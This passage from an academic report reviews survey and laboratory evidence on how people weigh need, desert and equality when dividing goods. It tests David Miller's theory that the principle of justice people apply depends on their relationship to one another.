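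| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith gets the rest | 800 mg | 800 mg | 1,600 mg |
| Jones gets all the grapefruit, Smith all the avocados | 1,200 mg | 600 mg | 1,800 mg |

Splitting each fruit equally wastes the avocados that go to Jones. The maximin rule, which makes the worse-off person as well off as possible, gives Jones eight grapefruit. A utilitarian who wants the most vitamin overall gives him all twelve, since each grapefruit does twice as much for him as for Smith. A market that starts from equal shares leads to the same division, because Smith will swap grapefruit for avocados one for one and Jones trades away all his avocados.

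The arithmetic stays the same if the numbers stand for pleasure instead of milligrams, so a theory based only on how much each person benefits should give the same answer in both versions, but people give different answers. *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, a later paper by Bar-Hillel and Yaari (1992), reports that most respondents wanted to divide the fruit in proportion to need, which favours the person who gets less out of each fruit. If Smith needs twice as many grapefruit as Jones, he should get eight of the twelve. Insofar as respondents took tastes into account, they instead gave more to the person who enjoyed the fruit more. If Smith only believed that grapefruit were less nutritious than Jones thought, only a minority adjusted the shares in proportion.

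These results are a problem for anyone who thinks that people weigh only benefits. They are also a problem for Miller, since Jones and Smith have the same relationship in every version. He can reply that the principle of need never covered tastes, because people can reasonably do without a favourite fruit. That seems right, but then the kind of claim a person makes explains part of the variation in people's judgements, and the relationship explains only the rest. Bar-Hillel also points out that real problems aren't labelled as matters of need or taste, which makes people's verdicts hard to predict outside a questionnaire.

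In *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, Bauer and Romann tested how strongly people favour need when dividing goods. They asked 400 people, recruited to match the German population in age, gender and household income, to divide 1,000 logs of firewood between two strangers, A and B, who had each chopped 500. A usually needed more wood because a metabolic disease required A to keep a warmer room. Every respondent judged 20 cases. In half of them A was born with the disease, and in the other half A had caused it by smoking heavily against a doctor's advice. The researchers also varied how much wood each person needed and whether there was enough for both.

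On average A received about 58 per cent of the wood, although both had done the same work. A's share rose by roughly 0.44 percentage points for each extra point of A's share in the total need, so people took need into account, but only partly. When A needs 1,800 logs and B needs 200, dividing in proportion to need would give A 900 logs, but the estimates imply that people gave A about 656. That leaves B with 344, well over what B needs, while A has little more than a third of the logs needed to keep warm. An average like this could come from many people compromising in the same way, or from some splitting equally while others followed need.

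Blame made surprisingly little difference. The smoker lost 1.7 percentage points, or 17 logs out of 1,000, and still got more than half. A surplus of wood mattered more, raising A's share by 3.7 points even though an equal split would have covered both people's needs. A larger share for A could still make sense, because in the scenario they could store spare wood for later winters, when A would presumably be cold again, and B could give up some logs without going short.

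Bauer and Romann also varied what the wood was for. Some respondents read that the two strangers needed it to survive the winter, and others that they needed it for a decent life, to take part in social gatherings, or to heat the studios where they made art. The shares hardly differed. But when the same people rated all four kinds of need from 1 to 7 at the end, survival averaged 6.4 and the freedom to use one's studio 3.8. Respondents apparently cared about the distinction but didn't apply it when they saw only one kind of need. Bauer (2025), in *Hot Off The Press*, reports that later work found the same ranking in people's judgements of distributions, with survival first, then decency, belonging and autonomy. A detail may therefore have no effect in a study only because respondents had nothing to compare it with.

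Many participants also did not read carefully. Bauer and Romann excluded a further 166 people, 29 per cent of those who took part, for getting more than one of three control questions wrong.

### Four situations in one questionnaire

The study closest to Miller's question is *Disentangling Justice* (2022), by the Swiss sociologist Sandra Gilgen. In most vignette studies, people rate a single person's pay as too high or too low, so they can call everyone underpaid. Gilgen instead asked respondents to divide a fixed sum, between 3,000 and 30,000 Swiss francs, among three people. They could choose any amounts, including equal ones, but giving one person more left less for the other two.

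The questionnaire set this task in four situations: sharing part of one's lottery winnings among three friends, dividing a year-end bonus among three employees as their boss, dividing an inheritance among one's three grown-up children, and dividing scholarship money among three students. The descriptions varied how needy each person was, for example by mentioning children, poor health or a tight financial situation. They also varied what Gilgen calls merit, which corresponds roughly to Miller's desert. Merit meant dedication, performance and years with the company for employees; reliability, trustworthiness and the length of the friendship for friends; having been attentive and helpful for the grown-up children; and effort and grades for students.

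Gilgen drew her main sample from a commercial address register that covered over a third of the Swiss population. She wrote to roughly 4,500 people in 2018, and 1,789 answered. She also surveyed 1,081 students at the University of Bern and 358 graduate students at Princeton, though only about one in ten of the students she invited took part.

The table gives her estimates for the main sample. The first two columns of figures show the average share given to a man with a Swiss name who scored high on both need and merit, or low on both. An equal share would be 33 per cent.

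| Situation | High need and merit | Low need and merit | What moved the shares more | Equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 60% | 7% | Need | 20–29% |
| Work | 57% | 12% | Merit | 20–29% |
| Family | 39% | 26% | Merit, slightly | 68–74% |
| Scholarships | 49% | 16% | Need | 20–29% |

(The ranges for equal splits cover men and women, with women usually somewhat more inclined to split equally. In one worked example Gilgen gives the neediest and most deserving employee 35 per cent, but 57 per cent fits her other estimates.)

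At work, an employee with high merit and low need received 48 per cent on average, while one with high need and low merit received only 20 per cent. Top performance and top dedication each raised the share by about 15 percentage points compared with the lowest levels. Among friends, a tight financial situation raised the share most, by 11 points, followed by reliability in hard times at 9. A needy but unreliable friend got more than a reliable one who needed nothing.

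In the scholarship task, having parents with little money added 13 points and having to leave the family home added 9, while the best grades added only 2. In the inheritance task, no detail was worth more than 6 points, because most people simply divided the inheritance into three.

The students produced similar patterns, except for scholarships. Bern students gave 44 per cent to a needy applicant with weak merit and 18 per cent to a strong applicant who needed no help. Princeton students gave them 28 and 41 per cent respectively. Both groups divided the same good among the same kinds of applicant, so they disagreed about which principle suits scholarships. Miller's theory can survive some such disagreement.

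### Where the results match Miller's predictions

Gilgen took her predictions from the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Alan Fiske, who connect each principle to the aims of a relationship, and did not set out to test Miller. She expected merit to dominate at work because it raises productivity, equality among friends because it prevents conflict, need in families because members care for each other's welfare, and a mixture of need and merit for scholarships. Miller agrees about work and the family, but he would apply need among friends if they feel bound to look after one another, because they then form a small solidaristic community.

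The work results fit Miller well, and a later study supports them but also shows some of their limits. *From principles to practice* (Gilgen and Zangger, 2025) uses data from a 2019 Swiss survey in which respondents divided 18,000 francs in monthly pay among a cleaner, a nurse and a doctor at the same hospital. Respondents gave very dedicated staff about 825 francs more than staff who showed little dedication. They gave about 300 francs more to staff with children, but nothing extra for poor health. The largest gap was between occupations, with doctors getting about 3,150 francs more than cleaners.

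Dedication is better evidence than occupation that respondents were rewarding desert. The doctor's premium may reward training and skill, but Gilgen and Zangger acknowledge that it may also reflect the job's status. Respondents may also have been copying the pay differences they already know. Other details influenced respondents in ways that few people would defend. They gave women about 225 francs less than men, and men with Arabic or Serbo-Croatian names about 170 to 180 francs less than men with Swiss names. Respondents with higher incomes also gave more to the doctor and less to the cleaner.

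These results are useful to Miller, who wants to correct public opinion for distortion. Hardly anyone would say outright that a nurse should earn less because her name is Leila, so a direct question would miss the bias. Randomly varying the names reveals the bias and gives an estimate of its size, so a researcher can exclude it when working out which principle people follow. The researcher still has to decide which factors count as distortions, such as gender, and which do not, such as dedication.

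The results for friends fit Miller's account better than Gilgen's own. Need had the strongest single effect, and equal splits were about as rare as at work. But merit counted nearly as much, which Miller's account doesn't predict. One explanation is that Gilgen's measures of merit also indicate how close the friends are. Someone you have known for 14 years and "can trust with anything" is a closer friend than someone you met two years ago and have to be careful around. Respondents may have given more to closer friends without thinking those friends deserved more.

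Miller's theory fails most clearly for the family, his leading example of a community governed by need. About seven in ten respondents split the money equally, regardless of need. Having two children raised a friend's share by 8 percentage points but a son's or daughter's by only 3, and poor health raised them by 8 and 2 points. Being helpful raised the share by 5 or 6 points, so even respondents who departed from equality didn't favour need.

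Gilgen thinks the choice of an inheritance may explain this, since parents are strongly expected to treat their children equally in a will. *Unequal but just?* (Tisch and Gutfleisch 2022) provides some evidence for her view from a study of money that parents give during their lifetimes. German law guarantees each child a minimum share of an estate but hardly regulates gifts, and earlier research suggests that parents divide gifts equally much less often than bequests. In 2020, 714 respondents in Germany each read three descriptions of a couple with a son and a daughter and said how the parents should divide a gift. The descriptions varied which child was older, which was unemployed and which helped in the parents' household.

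Equal division was again widespread, but respondents also accepted larger gifts to a child who was unemployed or who helped at home. They gave more weight to help from a son than from a daughter, and more weight to a daughter's unemployment than to a son's. Tisch and Gutfleisch also cite an earlier German study in which 79 per cent of respondents gave more money to a child who helped care for a grandmother than to one who didn't.

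So people do think need should affect how families divide money, but they also give weight to equality and to payment for help. Miller could say that parents default to equality because it protects them from accusations of favouritism. This is plausible for a will, since the children will compare their shares. It is less convincing for Gilgen's task, where respondents knew exactly who was ill and who was struggling, and no real children could complain. In the hearing-aid example that opened this report, one child lacks something essential. Gilgen's grown-up children are at worst in poor health and short of money, and need may only take priority in a family when it is more serious than that.

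It is hard to judge whether people's answers about scholarships fit Miller's theory. If the students count simply as fellow citizens, his principle is equality, but people chose an equal split less often here than in any other case. However, he also expects people to award university places by merit, and he counts the nation among the communities governed by need. As with hospital treatment, we can't tell from his theory in advance which principle applies.

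### Did the same people change their minds?

Gilgen's questionnaire presented the four tasks one after another, and her main analysis of each covers 1,736 respondents, so the same people apparently judged all four. But she compares the averages for each situation and doesn't follow individuals from one to the next. The averages could differ a lot between situations even if many people applied one principle throughout.

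Gilgen's figures do set a lower limit on the share of people who divided equally in the family and unequally at work. Among men, 68 per cent split the inheritance equally and at most 25 per cent split the bonus equally, so if these are the same men, the share is at least 43 per cent. For women it is at least 45 per cent. Some of these people may not have changed principles, because someone who always follows need or merit will split equally when the three recipients seem evenly matched, as Gilgen notes. Still, it is hard to see why children would seem evenly matched so much more often than employees. A substantial share of the respondents seem to have judged by context, though less often in the way Miller describes.

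It is less certain that the relationship caused the change. Gilgen varied the details independently within each situation, so she can say with some confidence that a friend's poor health raised his share. But almost everything differs from one situation to the next. Friends share a windfall, employees share a bonus, children share an estate, and the respondent is a winner in one case and a boss in another. A bonus is by definition a reward for work, so people who sort cases by the meaning of the good, as Walzer does, would also favour merit there.

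The measures of need differ too. The descriptions of friends, children and students mentioned money troubles, which had the largest effect of any detail in both the friends and the scholarship tasks. The descriptions of employees didn't mention them. Need might have counted for more at work if respondents had read that one of the three employees couldn't pay the rent. Gilgen recognises that her measures aren't fully comparable and recommends more uniform ones. A cleaner test of Miller's theory would keep the money, its source and the recipients' circumstances the same, and change only whether the three people are relatives, colleagues or strangers.

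### Abstract questions and concrete people

The survey's level of detail can also change people's answers. Many philosophers believe people can't deserve more money because of luck they didn't control, such as inborn talent. Miller disagrees, because he thinks we admire a musician's skill without asking how she came by it, and that ordinary judgements of desert work the same way. The stronger fruit picker from the previous section raises the same question.

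In *Is Desert in the Details?*, Freiman and Nichols tested whether non-philosophers think people deserve the extra money they earn because of genetic advantages. They asked some participants to suppose that some people make more money than others solely because of genetic advantages. Others read about Amy and Beth, two jazz singers who practise equally hard. Beth has the better voice because of her genes, so she draws bigger audiences and earns more. A third version described two jugglers. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the genetically advantaged deserve the extra money.

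The average answer to the abstract question was 2.78, on the disagreeing side of the midpoint of 4. The averages were 4.57 for the singers and 4.86 for the jugglers. Ratings of whether the extra money was fair followed the same pattern, at 2.72, 4.71 and 5.5. Each comparison had only about thirty people, and different people answered each version, so the study can't show that any one person holds both views. But if the result is right, the public agrees with the philosophers on the general question and with Miller on specific cases like Beth's.

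Freiman and Nichols discuss which answer deserves more trust but don't choose. Concrete cases may stir up emotions that cloud people's judgement, or distract them with irrelevant details. But judgements of desert are nearly always about particular individuals, and Miller thinks they depend on feelings like admiration and gratitude, which an abstract question may not arouse.

They also compare justice with grammar, as Rawls did. Many English speakers would accept the rule that a name must come before any pronoun that refers to it, but they would also accept "Before she sat down, Mary closed the window", which breaks the rule. A linguist would trust their verdict on the sentence and discard the rule. If a sense of justice works like a sense of grammar, we should trust the verdict on Beth. That would be awkward for Rawls, who thought that one of the fixed points of our considered judgements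 was that nobody deserves the benefits of natural talent.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of concreteness, because the versions also differ in other ways. Amy and Beth both practise hard, and Beth's audiences choose to hear her. The abstract question mentions neither work nor customers, so a reader might picture someone who was born good-looking and does no work. Testing whether concreteness makes the difference would require an abstract question about people who work equally hard and sell to willing buyers.

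Either way, the result is awkward for Miller, who, according to Baderin, takes only general principles from the public. In this study, the general principle people endorsed counts against his view of desert, while their judgments about specific cases support it.

### Choices, reasons and conduct

A vignette study can show that people respond to a detail and roughly how strongly, but usually not why. Gilgen's figures therefore don't show whether respondents rewarded the best employee because they thought she deserved it or to make the others work harder.

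Researchers can sometimes separate two reasons by choosing a case where only one applies. For example, parents might reward a helpful daughter to repay her or to encourage her to keep helping. An inheritance normally comes too late to encourage help, unless the children know what is in the will. The extra 5 or 6 points that helpful children received in Gilgen's family task therefore look more like repayment. But each such case rules out only one explanation, and researchers have to think of that explanation first.

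Watching what people do would not solve this problem either, because, as Tisch and Gutfleisch point out, real gifts are often consistent with several principles at once. A parent who pays an unemployed daughter's rent may be meeting her need or repaying her for the help around the house that she now has time to give. In a vignette, the researcher decides which of these facts is present.

The drawback is that the answers have no consequences. As Herreiner and Puppe (2007) note, critics often object that questionnaires on fairness give people too little incentive to answer carefully or honestly. Having no stake limits the influence of self-interest, but it also lets people be generous without giving anything up. Gilgen's lottery winners gave 60 per cent of the money to a needy and loyal friend, but the money was imaginary and the questionnaire had already set it aside for friends. The result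 doesn't show how much of a real prize they would have shared.

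## Laboratory experiments on dividing resources

Gilgen's respondents imagined both the winnings they gave away and the friends who received them. In a laboratory experiment, people can divide real money that they will take home, and the researcher can create a relationship between them instead of asking them to imagine one. If the researcher assigns teammates at random, later differences in how people treat teammates and strangers probably come from the teamwork rather than from the kinds of people who choose to spend time together.

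But real money brings back self-interest. Someone who keeps most of the pot may think she deserves it, or she may just want it.

### Need among teammates and strangers

On Miller's account, need should count for more among people with closer ties. Kittel, Schwaninger and Szendrö (2022), in *Need-based Justice beyond Close Social Ties*, tested this idea with 360 students at the University of Hamburg. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards.

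Most of the students began in teams of three, with ten minutes to find 15 words in a grid of letters. Each member's screen hid two letters that the other two could see, so they had to help each other through a chat window. If the team succeeded, its members earned 4 points, which the researchers later exchanged for euros. Students in a control group did a similar puzzle alone.

The students then bargained in groups of three over 24 points. They sent one another private offers, each proposing a division among all three. As soon as one player accepted an offer, it became final for the whole group, so any two players could decide what the third received. If nobody accepted an offer within three minutes, all three got nothing. Each group bargained eight times, and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen round.

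To represent need, the researchers gave each player a threshold. Only players who received at least that many points could go on to a final stage, where they could earn more by solving puzzles. Everyone knew all three thresholds, which ranged from equal (5 each) to very unequal (0, 1 and 14). They always added up to 15, and there were 24 points to divide, so the group could meet everyone's need. But players earned nothing for meeting someone else's need, and two of them could split all the points between themselves.

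Some groups consisted of three former teammates, and others of three people from different teams. In a third set of groups, two former teammates bargained with an outsider. The members of the control group had all worked alone.

All three players reached their thresholds in 74 per cent of cases, and the four kinds of group did not differ significantly in direct comparisons, so closeness alone didn't seem to matter. However, outsiders with large needs reached their thresholds significantly less often than teammates with large needs. Outsiders with small or middling needs did about as well as teammates.

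The 74 per cent is weaker evidence about need than it appears, because an equal split gives each player 8 points, which is enough for everyone in four of the eight sets of thresholds. In those rounds, people who cared only about equality would still have met every need. Dividing by need differs from dividing equally only when someone needs 9 points or more, and outsiders did worse in those rounds. People seem to have been more willing to give more than an equal share to a former teammate than to an outsider, which is closer to Miller's prediction than the overall result suggests.

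Other results fit his prediction less well. In a regression that controlled for the thresholds and the round, all three kinds of group with experience of teamwork met needs more often than the control group. The estimated advantage was smallest for groups of three former teammates, who should have done best if closeness were the reason, and largest for groups of people from three different teams. The regression should be read with some caution because its 2,880 observations come from only 120 groups, each of which bargained repeatedly. Still, it provides no evidence that need counts for more the closer people are. The treatment of outsiders looks more like favouritism, which can occur only when a group includes an outsider.

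Kittel and colleagues also considered whether players met each other's needs in order to increase the group's total earnings. Players expected to earn about 7 points in the final stage, but groups with higher expectations were no more likely to meet everyone's needs. The researchers think players more likely wanted to give everyone the chance to take part. But groups met everyone's needs less often in later rounds and when the thresholds were more unequal.

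### Can ten minutes create a community?

In a separate check, people showed how close they felt to someone by choosing from pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. They felt closer to former teammates than to members of other teams, so the word puzzle had some effect. Making the teams compete didn't significantly strengthen that effect.

But people can feel a little closer to someone without feeling the obligation to look after her that members of a solidaristic community feel. Under Miller's classification, three strangers who solve a puzzle because each will be paid are an instrumental association. He would expect them to divide by desert, but nobody had done anything to earn the 24 points. The lack of a difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence against his theory. A difference would also have been weak evidence for it, since it would have shown only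 that mild friendliness makes people more generous.

Neuhofer, in *Need-Based Justice and Communication in Social Exchange Networks*, tested Miller's claim directly and created closeness in other ways. She varied how she matched people, whether they dealt with each other repeatedly, and how freely they could communicate. Her first results suggest that people give up some profit to meet the needs of even fairly distant partners, and that they follow the need principle more often in closer relationships. This supports Miller more than the Hamburg study does. But people who will meet again have a selfish reason to be generous, because the favour may be returned, and people who can talk freely can plead their case. Either could lead people to give more weight to need without thinking that justice requires it.

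Researchers could avoid the problem of artificial communities by recruiting real friends or families. But they would then lose the main advantage of random assignment, because friends differ from strangers in many ways besides being friends.

### Justice or generosity between friends

Suppose people do give more weight to need when dividing things between friends. We can't tell from the amounts they give whether they think justice requires this, or think friends should be generous and not worry too much about justice.

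In 1983 the psychologists Helmut Lamm and Thomas Schwinger asked people to divide resources between two recipients, one of whom had greater needs. They described the recipients either as close friends or as superficial acquaintances, and told half of the participants to make the division just. Miller reports that this instruction led people to give more weight to need when the recipients were acquaintances and less when they were close friends.

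In Miller's explanation, thinking about justice weakened the generous idea that only need should count between friends. He cites David Hume, who called justice a "cautious, jealous virtue" that nobler motives might replace among people who cared enough about each other. On this reading, justice between friends depends on desert and equality as well as need. That would also help explain why Gilgen's respondents gave merit nearly as much weight as need when they divided money among friends.

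This reading is a difficulty for Miller's theory. If asking people to divide justly makes them treat friends and acquaintances more alike, some of the variation that looks like contextualism about justice is really variation in generosity. The sample was rather small, and people may still have given need more weight between friends after the instruction. But the experiment is a good reason not to infer views about justice directly from how people divide money. The Hamburg students, for instance, could have met a teammate's need out of kindness and still thought that an equal split would have been just.

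### Choosing a rule for incomes

Another way to deal with self-interest is to keep people from knowing which choice would benefit them. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then choose the difference principle to govern income.

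The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran a real version of this thought experiment. They told groups of students that the students would earn money by doing a task, but not what the task was, so nobody knew whether she would be good at it. Each group then had to agree on a principle for distributing the income. It could maximize the lowest income, as the difference principle recommends, or maximize the average income. It could also maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income or limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

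Suppose, for example, that a group had these schemes to choose from.

| Scheme | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| A | £15,000 | £22,000 |
| B | £12,000 | £30,000 |
| C | £5,000 | £34,000 |

The difference principle selects A, however much the others would gain under B. Maximizing the average selects C. A group that wants the highest average but insists on a minimum of £10,000 will choose B.

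*Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach, Scott and colleagues, 2003) reports that 78 per cent of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, and only 1 per cent chose Rawls's difference principle. This result counts against the view that ordinary people who don't know their own prospects would agree with Rawls.

Rawls could reply that laboratory experiments don't reproduce the choice he had in mind. The parties in his original position choose for their whole lives, and the worst outcome could be terrible. A student who does badly in an experiment goes home with a little less money, so she has less reason to put the lowest income first. The reply is fair, but it makes the difference principle harder to support with evidence, since no experiment could put people's whole lives at stake.

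A group's choice may also be a compromise. Someone who worries most about the poorest and someone who wants the highest average can both accept a guaranteed minimum, even if it is neither's first choice. A student who doesn't know where she will end up may also still vote out of self-interest, choosing a minimum as cheap insurance for herself without thinking about whether it is fair to anyone else.

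The result mildly supports Miller's theory. A guaranteed minimum resembles a principle of need, and letting people keep more if they earn more leaves room for desert. Groups that combine the two look more like pluralists than like followers of a single principle. But the groups chose for only one situation, so their choice can't show whether they would use different principles in others.

### Judging a society from outside

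People who advise a society they don't belong to have nothing to gain from their advice, so they don't need a veil of ignorance. In a 1993 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, participants advised an imaginary society on its distribution of income, after learning how much incomes there depended on merit. When incomes depended mostly on luck, participants tended to prefer equality to a higher average income. The researchers also found considerable support for Rawls.

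Michelbach and colleagues doubt the second finding, because the earlier experiment measured inequality by the gap between incomes rather than their ratio. If incomes of £10,000 and £40,000 both double, the gap grows from £30,000 to £60,000, though the richer person still has four times as much. They argue that measuring inequality by the gap makes it hard to distinguish people who want equality from people who want the poorest to have as much as possible.

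In 2001 Scott and colleagues separately varied four factors: how equal incomes were, how high the average was, how far income depended on merit, and whether people's basic needs were met. Each factor independently influenced participants' judgments, and most participants considered all or most of them at once. Women favoured equality more than men did, though they cared less about it when merit explained more of the differences in income. The role of merit did not affect how much men cared about equality.

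In a 2003 follow-up, the same team asked each participant to rate nine income distributions from 0 to 10. The average income was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth. In some pairs of societies, the poorest members had less money in the more equal society. An egalitarian would prefer that society, while a follower of the difference principle would prefer the richer, less equal one. This time a considerable minority made judgments consistent with the difference principle.

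So almost no groups choose the principle in one experiment, while a fair number of individuals choose it in another. This may be partly because a few supporters in each group would rarely get their way when everyone has to agree. People may also judge differently when they choose a rule for their own earnings than when they advise strangers. A philosopher asking whether an impartial public supports Rawls would therefore first have to say what kind of impartiality she means.

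The finding that people weigh several principles at once also does little to support Miller's theory over a universalist one. Miller can say that all his principles apply because the members of a society are at once fellow citizens, members of a nation and partners in an economy. But a universalist who weighs the same principles everywhere would expect the same result. To decide between them, researchers need to test whether the weights change with the relationship between the people involved.

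People's judgements depend on urgency as well as on relationships. Miller describes a 2009 study by John Scott and Brian Bornstein in which people gave need more weight after a flood than in normal times. The study also found that people wanted to reward unequal contributions even when they were dividing medicine, whose only use is to meet need. They were prepared to give some of it as a reward to a recipient who had no use for it while someone else still needed it.

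### Different ideals in the same situation

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues tried to estimate how many people hold each of three views about how to fairly divide what people have produced, rather than reporting only averages.

The researchers gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, then worth about 50 dollars. The students could keep this money or invest it in two games, putting up to 200 kroner into each. The researchers randomly assigned each student either a low rate of return, which doubled their investments, or a high one, which quadrupled them. In each game they paired two students, told each what the other had invested and produced, and asked both to propose a division of the total. They then carried out one of the proposals, chosen at random. Economists call this a dictator game because the other player has to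 accept the division, unlike in an ultimatum game, where she can refuse it.

A strict egalitarian thinks the two players should always share the total equally. A libertarian thinks each should keep what she produced. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not their luck, so she divides the total in proportion to what each player invested and ignores the rates of return. The table shows how many kroner each view gives to the first player.

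| First player's investment | Second player's investment | Amounts produced | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, quadrupled | 100, quadrupled | 800 and 400 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| 200, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 800 and 400 | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| 200, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 800 and 200 | 500 | 667 | 800 |
| 100, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 400 and 400 | 400 | 267 | 400 |

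Each player produces the same amount in the first two rows. Only a liberal egalitarian changes her answer between them, because the difference between the players comes from a choice in the first row and from luck in the second.

The students' offers don't directly show what they thought was fair, because most of them also wanted money. On average they offered the other player 27 per cent of the total, and 31 per cent of offers were zero. Someone who kept 700 of 1,200 kroner might have thought 600 was fair and taken an extra 100, or thought 800 was fair and been generous.

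Cappelen and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that each student balances money against fairness. If X is the total, m the amount she thinks fair for herself and y the amount she keeps, then she tries to make the following as large as possible:

V = γy − β(y − m)² / 2X

The first term is the value of the money, and the second is her dislike of departing from what she thinks is fair, which rises faster the further she departs. A larger β means she cares more about fairness. Her best choice is y = m + (γ/β)X, which is the amount she thinks is fair plus a fraction of the total that shrinks as β grows. For example, a student in the middle of the estimated range who thought an equal split of 1,000 kroner was fair would offer about 350 and keep 650.

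How the amount a student thinks fair changes with investments and rates of return depends on her view of fairness. By comparing offers across different situations, the researchers could estimate how common each view was, but not which students held it. They estimated that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. The estimates assume that every student consistently holds one of these three views.

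This is a problem for Miller because the disagreement is hard to explain by context. When people disagree about whether to hire a relative, he can say that some put the family first and others the firm. These students had only one relationship to each other, as anonymous partners in a game, and they all knew the facts, but they still seem to have disagreed about what was fair.

Miller could say that the liberal egalitarians and libertarians both reward desert and disagree only about what makes someone deserving. Together they make up 56.5 per cent of participants, and desert seems not to matter at all to the other 43.5 per cent.

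A better reply for him is that the researchers had given the students the money, and investing it took no effort or skill. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all 300 kroner, half of them putting 200 into the first game and 100 into the second, and the other half doing the reverse. Many differences in investment within a pair therefore came only from how the two students had split the same sum between the games. It's hard to see why anyone should deserve more for that. Someone who believes that pay should depend on what people deserve could share the total equally here because she thinks neither player has earned more. A task that required real work would be a fairer test.

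### Does default equality rescue the theory?

People also tend to divide rewards for performance more equally than Miller's theory predicts. In his reply to Baderin and colleagues, Miller attributed this to default equality, the use of equal shares as a convenient fallback.

He defends the default partly because it limits injustice when we don't know who deserves what. Suppose you have £100 to divide between two people. You know that one deserves £70 and the other £30, but not which is which. If you guess, you will be right half the time, and otherwise each person will be £40 away from what she deserves. If you split the money equally, each will be £20 away. The average error is the same, but an equal split rules out the £40 error. It is also better on average if large injustices are disproportionately bad. If we measure injustice by the square of the error, for instance, each person's expected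 score is 800 when you guess and 400 when you split equally.

People who believe in desert therefore have a sensible reason to divide equally, and Miller didn't invent it simply to save his theory. But the reason applies only when people are uncertain, so the test is still whether equal division becomes less common when people know who did what and needn't fear being accused of bias.

The Norwegian experiment met these conditions fairly well. The students knew what each player had invested and produced, and neither the other players nor the researchers could find out how much any individual had earned. Even so, strict egalitarianism was the most common view. This is only weak evidence against default equality, because the students had done so little to deserve anything.

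The pull towards equality also has simpler explanations. People may weigh equality against desert even when they are certain who performed better, as Scott and colleagues' results suggest. Or the average may combine people who always divide equally with others who always reward performance. For example, two players might deserve 70 and 30 per cent of the money. If 40 per cent of people split it equally and the rest follow desert, the better performer will receive 62 per cent on average. Everyone will seem to compromise between desert and equality, although nobody divides the money that way.

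An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same people divide earnings from real work several times, with more or less reliable information about each worker's output. On Miller's account, people who split equally when the information is poor should divide more according to desert as it improves. People who weigh the two principles should still divide somewhat more equally than desert alone would require, even with perfect information, and committed egalitarians should keep splitting equally. Until someone finds the first pattern, default equality is a reasonable guess about why the theory's prediction failed, and researchers shouldn't count equal shares among workmates as support for the theory.

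## Rules and institutions as evidence of shared views

Hospitals and universities allocate scarce resources under rules that someone has to write down and defend. These rules are another source of evidence about people's ideas of justice, and they avoid some weaknesses of questionnaires and laboratory games. The rules have real stakes for people, and whoever drafts them has to decide how much each consideration counts.

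Suppose the members of a housing co-operative tell an interviewer that everyone there should get the same treatment. Yet for twenty years they have given the larger flats to families with children, and the childless members have never objected. The rule is probably better evidence of what they think is fair than the interview is. They answered the interviewer sincerely, but the question was vague and they didn't think of the flats.

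Miller considers this approach in his reply to Baderin and colleagues. He finds it plausible at first, especially for justice, because we learn what principles of justice mean by seeing people use them. He ends up preferring public opinion, but one of his critics thinks practices could solve a problem in his theory.

### Busen's "social knowledge"

Andreas Busen distinguishes two meanings of "what the people think". One is a sort of average of individual beliefs, which surveys measure. The other is what he calls "social knowledge", the norms that people maintain by taking part in shared practices and institutions. People learn these norms as they grow up, but their own beliefs don't always match them.

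Busen's example is child labour. We might agree that a child is anyone under 16 and still disagree about whether children may work, because that depends on what we think childhood is for. In a country with compulsory schooling and separate courts for young offenders, people treat childhood as a time for learning and protection. If a factory owner there wants to hire ten-year-olds, a critic can point out that the owner's view conflicts with practices he otherwise accepts, such as sending his own children to school.

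This gives Miller a way to criticise people's beliefs without claiming that philosophers can see a truth that others cannot. On Busen's reading, if someone denies that desert is the right principle for a firm, a philosopher can show that he is rejecting norms built into the firms around him. This brings Miller close to Walzer, who also looks for standards of justice in a society's own practices.

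Busen acknowledges the method's drawbacks. The critic can appeal only to norms that a society's practices already contain. Even a fact that holds everywhere, such as the existence of children, supports a universal principle only if people everywhere understand it in the same way, and finding that out would take historians and ethnographers. Powerful groups may also have produced the norms. In the slave society discussed earlier, the courts and markets would have supported slavery as firmly as public opinion did. Busen thinks the method is worthwhile despite these drawbacks, but says he might not blame a philosopher who took the easier route of theorising without it.

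### How organisations divide scarce goods

In *Local Justice* (1992), Jon Elster studied the rules organisations use to choose students for college, patients for transplants, workers for layoffs and men for the army. He calls this subject "local justice" because separate organisations make the decisions, and they hand out the good or burden itself rather than money.

In *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*, Pies and Viebranz (2007) set out the principles Elster found that organisations use to allocate goods. Some treat everyone alike, through equal shares, lotteries or taking turns. Others depend on time, as queues and seniority do, or on a person's status, such as age or place of residence. Organisations also consider how much someone needs the good, how much they would benefit from it, and what they have contributed. Elster says a mixture of principles is the "virtually exceptionless"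 rule.

That is awkward for Miller, who would have to say which part of a mixed rule belongs to which relationship.

Some of Elster's principles may also have little to do with justice. Organisations increasingly prefer rules that leave officials no discretion and give applicants no chance to cheat, and often adopt them after a scandal over bribery or favouritism. A firm that lays off its newest workers first may think long service deserves a reward, or it may only want a rule that managers can't manipulate.

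Elster nevertheless thinks that the people who make these rules share a general outlook, which he calls "truncated utilitarianism". They try to maximise total welfare but give up some of it to guarantee everyone a minimum. The guarantee doesn't cover people who fall below the minimum through their own choices, though Elster allows some exceptions. This outlook resembles the rule that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose for incomes, and a universalist could accept it. So Elster finds a single theory behind practices that Miller would use as evidence for several principles.

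### Who goes home first?

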